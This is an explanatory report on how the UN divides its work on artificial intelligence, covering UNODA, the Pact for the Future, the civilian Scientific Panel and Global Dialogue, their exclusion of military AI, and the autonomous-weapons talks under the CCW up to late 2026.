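# The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Pact for the Future and the division of UN work on AI

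## What the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs does and where AI falls in the UN

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) is the part of the United Nations Secretariat that supports governments in their talks on limiting and abolishing weapons. Most of its work concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with conventional arms such as rifles and landmines. It also supports the UN's talks on weapons that pick and attack targets on their own and, more recently, on other military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Civilian AI falls to other UN bodies, chiefly a scientific panel and a global dialogue that governments created in 2025.

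Governments chose this division. In September 2024, UN members adopted the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging political agreement. It covers military AI in its main text but leaves it out of the annex on digital technology. But a clinic and an artillery unit can use the same AI model, so anyone who wants governments to deal with a particular use of AI has to know which forum is allowed to discuss it and whether that forum can produce binding rules.

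### A small office in the Secretariat

According to UNODA, the office dates from 1982, when the UN set up a Department for Disarmament Affairs. The UN merged it into the political department in 1992, made it a separate department again at the end of 1997 and gave it its present name in 2007. Its formal goal is still "general and complete disarmament", with nuclear weapons as the first priority, and AI is a recent and fairly small addition to its work.

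Izumi Nakamitsu has led UNODA since 1 May 2017 as High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, with the rank of Under-Secretary-General. She came from the UN Development Programme, where she ran the crisis response unit, and before that she worked in peacekeeping, according to the European Leadership Network's profile *Izumi Nakamitsu*.

The United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) records that the General Assembly, in which all UN members sit, approved 73 posts and $19.1 million for UNODA for 2025. The $19.1 million is about 0.5 per cent of the UN's regular budget, which members fund through compulsory dues. Voluntary contributions, mostly tied to particular projects, were expected to add 46 posts and $19.6 million, bringing the total to 119 posts and $38.7 million. The office depends on donors even more than those plans suggest, since voluntary money covered 60 per cent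 of its actual spending in 2024.

In April 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a modest increase for UNODA in 2026, to 75 regular posts and $20.4 million. One new post was for a junior political officer in its Science, Technology and International Security Unit, to help with a growing number of requests on emerging technologies. The UN's finances then worsened, and in September Guterres put forward the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), which proposed cutting 15.1 per cent of resources and 18.8 per cent of posts across the Secretariat compared with 2025. The Assembly adopted a budget of $3.45 billion that largely reflects those cuts, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The average cuts are not a reliable guide to UNODA's own, because Guterres aimed the reductions mainly at larger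 departments. The April figures predate the cuts, so they are not a reliable guide to the office's size in 2026 either.

UNIDIR, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, is separate from UNODA, though people often confuse the two. It is an autonomous research institute with its own board of trustees, to which its director reports in papers such as the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026). UNIDIR studies the questions that come up in the meetings UNODA services, and it can reach conclusions that no government has approved. Financial pressure is pushing the two closer together. According to a United Nations (2026) report on the board's work, members noted uncertainty over reductions in the institute's subsidy from the regular budget and heard about plans to make its work fit better with UNODA's while keeping its research independent.

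### What UNODA can and cannot do

UNODA does the work of a secretariat in the military AI talks. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the subject. UNODA handles such requests by inviting submissions, reading them and drafting the report that the Secretary-General then issues in his own name. It received 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states, and Guterres published the report in June 2025. That December the Assembly decided to hold a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026. According to the text that UNODA reproduces, the office was to provide the support needed to convene the meeting and then "a written factual summary". Because the summary must be factual, UNODA can record what delegations said but has no authority to turn their remarks into agreed conclusions.

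The office also trains officials through two global fellowship programmes and through workshops, mostly on small arms, at its regional centres. It keeps the databases in which governments report their arms transfers and military spending.

UNODA cannot vote, negotiate on anyone's behalf or make a government comply. It comes closest to policing when it supports the Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, for which the United Nations says it has 638 experts on call. That mechanism is based on bans that governments had already agreed to. There is no such ban on autonomous weapons, so UNODA has nothing comparable to investigate.

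Still, whoever drafts the reports has some influence over what governments discuss next. Guterres ended his June 2025 report by recommending a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) see the Geneva meeting as a step in that direction, although the Assembly provided only three days of informal talks.

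### Who makes the decisions

Three forums matter on the military side, and their rules differ a great deal.

The General Assembly decides by vote. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, debates and votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly votes on them. No state has a veto, so the Assembly's December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6 even though Russia and the United States voted against it. Assembly resolutions like this one are recommendations and place no legal duty on any government, however it voted. The Assembly can also start negotiations on a treaty, but the treaty would bind only the states that join it.

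The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts particular weapons through protocols, which are legally binding on the states that accept them. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all the parties, has discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW. In November 2026, the parties extended the talks for two more years.

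The Security Council has 15 members and can impose obligations on every UN member state. A decision needs nine votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The Council held formal meetings on AI in 2023, 2024 and September 2025. South Korea convened the 2025 meeting for an exchange of views and did not seek a decision.

The major military powers can block binding limits on military AI in the CCW and the Council, which could adopt them. A government that wants such limits can outvote those powers in the Assembly, but the result wouldn't bind them.

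### Autonomous weapons and the rest of military AI

UN documents use the terms "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) and "AI in the military domain", which are easily confused. LAWS are usually described as weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. "AI in the military domain" is much broader. Governments that answered the Secretary-General's request for views mentioned intelligence and surveillance, support for commanders' decisions, cyber defence, logistics, training and peacekeeping. Taken literally, the broader term includes LAWS, but the General Assembly asked specifically for views on areas *other than* LAWS to avoid duplicating the CCW talks.

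The border between the two is unsettled because states have never agreed on a definition of LAWS. Bruun and colleagues describe two disputes from the 2025 meetings. The first was over the word "lethal", which is in the GGE's title and mandate. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it. Most other states wanted to drop it, arguing that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and that the word could exclude systems that injure people or destroy property. The second dispute was over the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore would count a weapon only if it identifies, selects and attacks targets by itself. They warned that without "identify", the group might end up discussing ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could make the category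 too narrow.

These arguments matter because each word added to the definition removes some weapons from the only talks working on a possible instrument. A system that recommends targets to an officer, who then decides whether to fire, is already outside the definition as usually described. It falls under AI in the military domain, where discussion is at a much earlier stage. In UNODA's budget, the United Nations lists the 2024 resolution on LAWS under multilateral negotiations and the one on military AI under "information and outreach", which reflects this gap.

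### The Pact for the Future and the civilian bodies

The General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future as resolution 79/1 on 22 September 2024. Its main text covers subjects from development finance to Security Council reform, and its commitments on peace and security include some on LAWS and military AI. The Global Digital Compact, an annex to the same resolution, covers digital technology and AI, but only in the non-military domain.

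Both parts are political commitments, so a government that ignores them breaks no treaty. They carry more weight inside the UN, because the Secretariat treats Assembly resolutions as instructions. UNODA counts the Pact among its mandates. In its first budget proposal for 2026, the UN sought more money to carry out the Pact, both for disarmament and for the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

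That second office is UNODA's closest civilian counterpart. It is also part of the Secretariat, and it supports the two bodies that grew out of the Compact. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts; the United Nations dates its creation to 26 August 2025. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and civil society compare approaches. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency based in Geneva, works on technical standards. The General Assembly's Second Committee handles economic and financial matters and considers technology mainly as a development issue.

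| Forum | What it covers on AI | How it decides | Main supporting office |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, First Committee | LAWS and AI in the military domain | Majority vote; resolutions do not bind states | UNODA |
| CCW and its GGE | LAWS | Consensus; a protocol binds the states that accept it | UNODA |
| Security Council | AI as it affects international peace and security | Nine votes and no veto; can bind all UN members | Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs |
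| General Assembly, Second Committee | Technology and economic development | Majority vote; resolutions do not bind states | Department of Economic and Social Affairs |
| Scientific Panel | Evidence on civilian AI | Publishes assessments; makes no rules | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Global Dialogue | Governance of civilian AI | Discussion; makes no rules | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with other UN bodies |

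### One model, two customers

A company might train a model to recognise objects in images and sell it to a hospital group, which uses it to flag possible tumours on scans. The Scientific Panel may assess the evidence on how well such tools work and for which patients they work poorly. Health officials may compare their rules for these tools in the Global Dialogue.

An army buys the same model and uses it to mark vehicles in drone footage for an intelligence officer, who decides what to do about them. The panel and the dialogue are not allowed to take this up. Governments can raise it in the First Committee and could raise it at the 2026 meeting in Geneva. The GGE is the wrong place for it because a person still chooses the target.

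A year later the army loads the model onto the drone itself, which now finds and strikes vehicles without anyone approving each attack. This falls to the GGE if the parties accept that the drone meets their description of LAWS. If a police force bought the drone, the case would fit poorly even there, because the CCW talks concentrate on the law of armed conflict. Bruun and colleagues report that many states welcomed two days of consultations in New York in 2025 partly because they could discuss how such uses affect human rights, including in law enforcement.

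The company has sold the same product in each case, so if the model misreads images taken in poor light, it will do so in both the hospital and the drone. Each specialised body, however, may examine only its own part of the problem. The full General Assembly or the Security Council could examine all of it, though neither has the technical staff of a scientific panel.

### The next Secretary-General

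Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and as of 4 December he had no successor. The Security Council recommends a candidate, whom the General Assembly then appoints. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led the Council's tenth straw poll on 30 November with 11 votes of encouragement and four against, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Eleven votes would be enough, but two of the four against came from permanent members, either of which could veto her.

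ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight votes for and five against, but only one of those five came from a permanent member. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the Council might need "contingency plans". The UN has not said what would happen if no one is chosen by January, but some diplomats speculate that a current under-secretary-general could act as caretaker.

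The vacancy matters for military AI because Guterres has pushed unusually hard for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, calling on states to conclude one by 2026. In November, states agreed only to keep talking until 2028. The next Secretary-General will decide whether to set a new deadline and will choose who leads UNODA.

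## How the UN's civilian AI bodies came to exclude military AI

Part of one sentence in the preamble of an August 2025 General Assembly resolution excludes military AI from the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. An expert group first proposed the two bodies, and governments then included them in an entirely civilian digital agreement. Diplomats in New York later tightened the restriction to civilian AI twice in about six weeks.

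### An expert group with seven recommendations

Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020 and convened it on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, it had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations, with expertise ranging from technology to anthropology and human rights. They served in a personal capacity, so their work did not commit any government. The UN describes their remit as analysis and recommendations on the international governance of AI, which is broad enough to include military AI.

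The group released its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), on 19 September 2024. It represents "a majority consensus", and individual members did not have to endorse every point. Its seven recommendations were for an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue on AI governance, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a framework for data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. None was for a body or process on weapons.

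The first two became the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue (IISD, 2025). Governments adopted the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact annexed to it, only three days after the report came out, so the negotiators presumably took the two ideas from the group's earlier work, which included an interim report in December 2023.

### A limit inherited from the Compact

In the Compact, governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue, and they limited the whole document to "the non-military domain". Better international governance of AI is only one of the Compact's five objectives, so the limit was not originally a decision about AI in particular. It applied to the panel and the dialogue because governments had included them in a digital policy agreement.

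The Assembly had already taken this approach in two 2024 resolutions on AI, one led by the United States in March and one by China in July. Both concentrated on civilian applications, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said at the time that the military side needed attention too. He pointed to the talks on lethal autonomous weapons and expressed support for a possible Assembly resolution on the subject. So China, at least, could leave military AI out of a civilian text and still want the UN to discuss it elsewhere.

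### How the drafts tightened the limit

The Compact left open how the two bodies would work. Costa Rica and Spain led negotiations on that from January 2025 and issued a first full draft in March. Later drafts changed the civilian limit and the plans for what governments would eventually agree on AI governance.

| Text | Date | What the civilian limit covers | Planned follow-up on AI governance |
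|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 2 | 4 June 2025 | The Compact | A chapter in the review of the Compact |
| Revision 3 | 24 June 2025 | The resolution itself | A separate Assembly resolution before the review |
| Revision 4 | 17 July 2025 | The resolution and the activities of both bodies | A negotiated declaration |
| Final text | 26 August 2025 | The resolution and the activities of both bodies | Consultations on "common understandings" |

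Revision 2 merely recalled that the Compact concerned the non-military domain. The paragraph on the panel's task, which was to assess research on the "opportunities, risks, and impacts" of AI, had no such limit. A panel member who wanted to write about AI in targeting could have argued that the limit applied to the Compact and that the panel's own task was wider, though this wouldn't have been a strong argument, since the panel owed its existence to the Compact.

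Revision 3 ruled out reading the resolution as a mandate to work on military AI. It declared that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists this among the draft's main changes. But the sentence covered only the resolution, not what the two bodies might do once they existed. The panel could write thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", and the chairs of the dialogue could pick its main topics, so either body might still have taken up military AI.

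Revision 4 dealt with that by extending the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The UN General Assembly kept the wording almost unchanged in its final resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, the activities of both bodies "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes", which, read literally, rules out even a passing mention.

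It is unclear which governments wanted military AI excluded. Costa Rica and Spain issued the drafts without attributing changes to particular governments, and neither Digital Watch nor CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), which traces the drafting, names any. The large military powers are the most obvious candidates, but a smaller state that wanted to protect the existing weapons talks would also have had a motive.

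The explicit exclusion first appeared in the same draft as the plan for a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance. The timing is only a hint about the reason, but a government that expected the UN to start writing general AI policy had more reason to keep its armed forces out of it. That plan proved contentious, according to CADE, and negotiators weakened it first to a declaration and then to consultations, but they kept the exclusion.

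The limit is also loose. It appears in the preamble, after the words "bearing in mind". The preamble guides how governments read a resolution, but the numbered paragraphs that create the two bodies contain no military exception. The Assembly did not define "military purposes" or name anyone to settle doubtful cases, so in practice the panel has to draw the line itself, knowing that the Assembly will review its mandate in 2027 or 2028.

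The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote. At the same meeting, the United States insisted on a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, but did not ask for one on the AI resolution. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN was still relevant to fast-moving technology.

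### What the two bodies do

The Scientific Panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing research, and the resolution gives them no power to demand data from companies or governments. Their main product is an annual summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel may therefore describe how often a type of system fails and what is known about preventing failures, but may not tell governments which rule to adopt. It can also publish shorter briefs on particular themes, and its co-chairs answer questions from the Assembly up to twice a year.

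The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside a larger conference. Governments and other participants discuss subjects such as safe AI systems, human rights, open-source models and the shortage of computing power and skills in poorer countries. They do not negotiate a text. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary in their own names. Both bodies must rely on existing UN resources and voluntary donations.

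The Secretary-General proposes the panel's members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

Guterres's list of 40 went to the Assembly on 12 February 2026, and the United States asked for a vote. The list passed by 117 to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour, as The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports.

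The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the organisation to return to its "core missions", naming international peace and security first. This seems at odds with the exclusion of military AI, since peace and security is the area where the two bodies are allowed to do least. But she was asking for less UN involvement in AI and did not suggest that the panel should study weapons.

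Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about a Russian-nominated expert who, it said, helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and urged the panel's members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

### The panel's first report and dual-use risks

The panel chose Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as co-chairs. They briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026, in a session recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members had met in Madrid in April. They had less than five months from their appointment to finish a preliminary report, which Bengio said would appear on 1 July, in time for the Geneva dialogue. The first full annual report is due in 2027.

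Bengio described a report in four parts. It would define AI and explain why the world needs an independent assessment, set out the current evidence, illustrate it with findings from particular fields, and end with gaps in the evidence, the scope of the panel's mandate and its next steps. Seven working groups had drafted it. Their subjects included progress in AI, the economy, human rights and democracy, and child safety, and one group covered both security and environmental effects. Every member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings.

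Ressa warned delegates that a text on which 40 people must agree is bound to drift towards the centre. She said they should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her caution applies even to the civilian risks the panel is free to study, and the exclusion of military AI limits the report further.

Some of the most serious AI risks have both a civilian and a military side. Criminals or a military cyber unit could use AI to break into a hospital's network. A small group or a government programme might use it to help make a biological weapon. Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, could begin in a company or a defence ministry. In his opening outline Bengio named rapidly advancing capabilities, the concentration of power, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human and children's rights "and many others". He did not single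 out cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, but the list was plainly incomplete, so the report may still cover them.

The resolution allows all three as long as the purpose is not military. The panel could assess how well current models find and exploit software flaws, and present the results as a risk to hospitals and banks, but it could not assess what an army could do with the same ability. Speakers in the Security Council face no such restriction. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told the Council in November 2026 that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours. A panel report could examine that figure as evidence about civilian networks, and the report would be just as useful to a military planner.

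### The November 2026 vote

After the dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July, governments fought over what to say about it. Russia proposed a draft resolution in the Assembly's Second Committee to review the two bodies' first year and confirm support for them. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI in development, and again left out military uses.

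The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian outlets report 42 abstentions. The EconoTimes article dates the vote 25 November, but the vote probably took place on the 24th, because Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) appeared shortly before midnight New York time that day.

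Western governments objected mostly to the process. Ireland, for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Britain said the vote itself proved that the text lacked consensus. The United States objected to the content, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

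Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, denied creating a duplicate process. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI, in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), reports that critics had also accused Russia of quoting selectively from the dialogue co-chairs' summary and of paying too much attention to open-source technology. Chumakov said Russia had removed the most problematic passages. He said the countries still opposed did not want the text to prioritise helping developing states or to express concern about a few companies and governments controlling the technology.

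Some governments belonged to neither camp. Mexico voted for the draft but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second dialogue. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

The governments disagreed about who should steer the civilian bodies and for whose benefit, but accepted that they would stay civilian. None of the reasons reported from either side concerned the exclusion of military AI.

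### Is the separation justified?

The main argument for the exclusion, that it made agreement possible, is plausible. Russia and the United States both let the August 2025 resolution pass, and both voted against the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons that December. A panel with authority to examine their weapons programmes would have given them a reason to object in August too. But the evidence is circumstantial, since the drafts don't show that any government made its support conditional on the exclusion.

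The agreement was also short-lived. The United States forced a vote on the panel's members less than six months later, and the November draft split the committee. Supporters of the exclusion can fairly reply that a dispute over weapons would have added to these quarrels. Even so, excluding military AI secured consensus on the founding resolution but little consensus afterward.

The exclusion's defenders can also say that the UN already has places to discuss military AI, an argument that was much stronger for autonomous weapons than for other military uses when the Assembly adopted the exclusion in August 2025. Autonomous weapons already had their own expert group under the CCW. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, dates the wider conversation about targeting, planning and intelligence analysis only to 2023. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that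 the first UN meeting on AI in the military domain did not take place until June 2026.

The duplication argument is stronger for the dialogue than for the panel. If the dialogue took up military AI, diplomats would have another place to repeat their positions, and some would use it to avoid the forums where binding rules are possible. A scientific panel would assess evidence instead. Delegates in the disarmament talks argue about what AI systems can reliably do, and no standing UN panel of scientists assesses the evidence for them. UNIDIR comes closest, but the Assembly does not appoint its researchers or debate their findings with them twice a year.

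The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025) describes governance of military AI as fragmented, with little coordination between the bodies involved and no penalty for ignoring voluntary principles. A shared scientific assessment could spare each forum from establishing the same technical facts separately, though it would not fix the lack of penalties.

People can learn quite a lot about military systems from the panel's civilian work, which weakens the case against the exclusion. If the panel documents a weakness in a hospital's model, an army's copy of that model will often have the same weakness. The exclusion limits only the panel's own work, so a diplomat at the weapons talks is free to quote its findings.

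But some questions arise only in war, such as how well an image recognition system works when an enemy is trying to fool it, or whether officers under fire check a computer's targeting advice or simply approve it. Much of the relevant evidence is secret, so a panel that relies on existing research would struggle with these questions even if the Assembly lifted the ban. Some relevant research has been published, but the panel is not currently allowed to assess it.

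On balance, excluding military AI seems sensible for the dialogue but a drawback for the panel. The resolution allows the Assembly to reconsider both mandates when it reviews the Compact at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, so it could treat the two differently then. To prepare for that review, the co-chairs of the second dialogue, in New York in 2027, are to consult governments on priorities for AI governance. Those consultations are part of the dialogue's work, so the civilian limit presumably applies to them. A government that wants the panel to study military AI will therefore probably have to raise it in the review itself.

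## What the Pact for the Future says on autonomous weapons and what followed

In the Pact for the Future, governments promised urgent talks on autonomous weapons but left open whether the talks should lead to binding rules. Supporters of a treaty have since won large majorities in New York but made much less progress in Geneva, where Russia and the United States can each block a decision. In November 2026 they settled for two more years of work on a document that may never be legally binding.

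### Action 27

The *Pact for the Future* makes its commitment on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in paragraph (b) of Action 27, which deals with new technologies and international security.

In the Pact, governments agreed to "advance with urgency discussions" on autonomous weapons, but they set no date. "Discussions" is a weaker term than "negotiations", which they used one paragraph earlier about preventing an arms race in outer space.

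Member states chose to hold the discussions in the existing GGE. This suited states that did not want the General Assembly to take over the subject, because the GGE cannot adopt anything without their consent.

The aim is "to develop an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so both camps can work on the same document while disagreeing about whether it should be binding. Governments were more specific about biological weapons in Action 26, which mentions "possible legally binding measures". The LAWS paragraph has no such phrase. It also allows for "other possible measures", which could be less formal than an instrument, such as exchanges of good practice.

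Governments also recognised that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including LAWS. Among other things, this law obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters. The GGE had agreed years earlier that it applies to LAWS, but the group's members disagree about whether it is enough.

Paragraph (d) covers military AI more broadly. Governments committed to "continue to assess the existing and potential risks" of military applications, along with the possible opportunities, in consultation with "relevant stakeholders". They named no forum or intended result. Three months later, the UN General Assembly cited this commitment in the preamble to its first resolution on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*.

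### Where the wording came from

Guterres had wanted much more. He called for a binding treaty by 2026 in his New Agenda for Peace, a policy paper of July 2023, and repeated the call in a 2024 report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. The treaty would ban LAWS that operate without human control or oversight and that armed forces cannot use lawfully. ABC News describes 2026 as his deadline for starting negotiations, but in the 2024 report he set it as the deadline for finishing them.

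Negotiators revised the Pact five times. Stop Killer Robots' *Pact for the Future directs states to advance discussions on killer robots* (2024) blames Russia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States for making the LAWS paragraph "significantly weaker" than in earlier drafts. The campaign complains that the final version identifies none of the risks and ignores the majority's wish for a binding instrument. The campaign is an interested party, and it does not say which government was responsible for which deletion.

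The central phrase predates the Pact by ten months. In November 2023 the CCW's parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

| Text | Verb | Product | Legal force of the product | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Agenda for Peace, July 2023 | Conclude | A treaty | Binding | 2026 |
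| GGE mandate, November 2023 | Consider and formulate | Elements of an instrument | Left open | Preferably the end of 2025, otherwise 2026 |
| Pact for the Future, September 2024 | Advance discussions | An instrument | Left open | None |
| CCW decision, November 2026 | Elaborate | An instrument | Left open, with a GGE recommendation to follow | Report in 2028 |

### The votes in New York

Austria and a varied group of co-sponsors have brought a resolution on LAWS to the Assembly every year since 2023. The first led to a report by the Secretary-General, for which 73 states submitted views. Russia objected from the start. Its representative told the First Committee that the draft sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

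Klare reports in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that the second resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, on 2 December 2024. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The resolution provided for two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, the first mandated meeting on autonomous weapons at UN headquarters.

Ninety-six states attended the meeting, which Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, opened with calls for a treaty. Delegates also discussed the risk of armed groups acquiring autonomous weapons. Some delegates liked the Assembly as a forum because every state has a mission in New York, while some states have none in Geneva. According to Bruun and colleagues, most still considered the CCW the best place for the subject, at least for now.

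The December 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States had voted for the previous text and Israel had abstained, but both now voted against. Bruun and colleagues attributed this partly to the change of administration in Washington and partly to growing international tension. The resolution asked the CCW's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations" but scheduled no new meeting.

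On 29 October 2026 the First Committee went further and called on the parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The draft passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, including China's. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

The majority stayed about the same size while the wording grew stronger. But the October draft also refers only to "an instrument", so a government that prefers voluntary guidelines could vote for it without contradicting its position.

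### What the experts agreed in September

The GGE worked from 2024 to 2026 on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. Support grew for a two-tier structure that would ban LAWS that armed forces cannot use lawfully and restrict the rest. States still disagreed about which weapons belonged in which tier.

They also argued about human control. By 2025 most accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", meaning that the degree of control depends on the circumstances. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC considered such control an implicit requirement of existing law. The United States considered it useful guidance on how to obey the law but not a legal requirement in itself. Under that view, using a weapon without such control would not alone break the law.

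In September 2025, 42 states declared the rolling text a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 had done so, according to Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for Stop Killer Robots.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, summarises it. The report's description of LAWS keeps both ideas that states had disputed in 2025, that the weapon identifies its own targets and that it can cause death. The description excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing.

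The report says that responsibility cannot pass to a machine and that states are to keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation, and be able to switch a weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too readily.

The Dutch government called this a breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a less flattering account from The Washington Post. The Post reported that American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement to operate the weapons in a "predictable and reliable" way in the last 15 hours of the session. The text also lost provisions on ethical considerations and a requirement for a human to review targets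 chosen by AI before an attack. The United States and Russia each brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller teams could not keep up with the rewriting.

The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and neither government answered its questions. Part of the story has some independent support. Two days before the report was adopted, Mexico's delegate welcomed references to "predictability, explainability and traceability" in the draft, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). The ICRC later noted that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text.

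The Post also found that the deleted passages resembled the Pentagon's 2023 policy, which includes provisions on human judgment. If so, American diplomats removed language from an international text that was close to rules their own armed forces already had to follow. President Trump had ordered a revision of that policy in June, which may partly explain the deletions, since a government that is rewriting its rules has a reason to keep the old ones out of an international document.

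### The Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with several rival plans for the GGE. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks a year. The United States wanted a voluntary document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

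In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that governments can update a voluntary document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS.

The points about speed are reasonable but hard to reconcile with a five-year timetable. The claim about civilians is also compatible with a treaty, since a ban on unpredictable weapons would not cover accurate ones.

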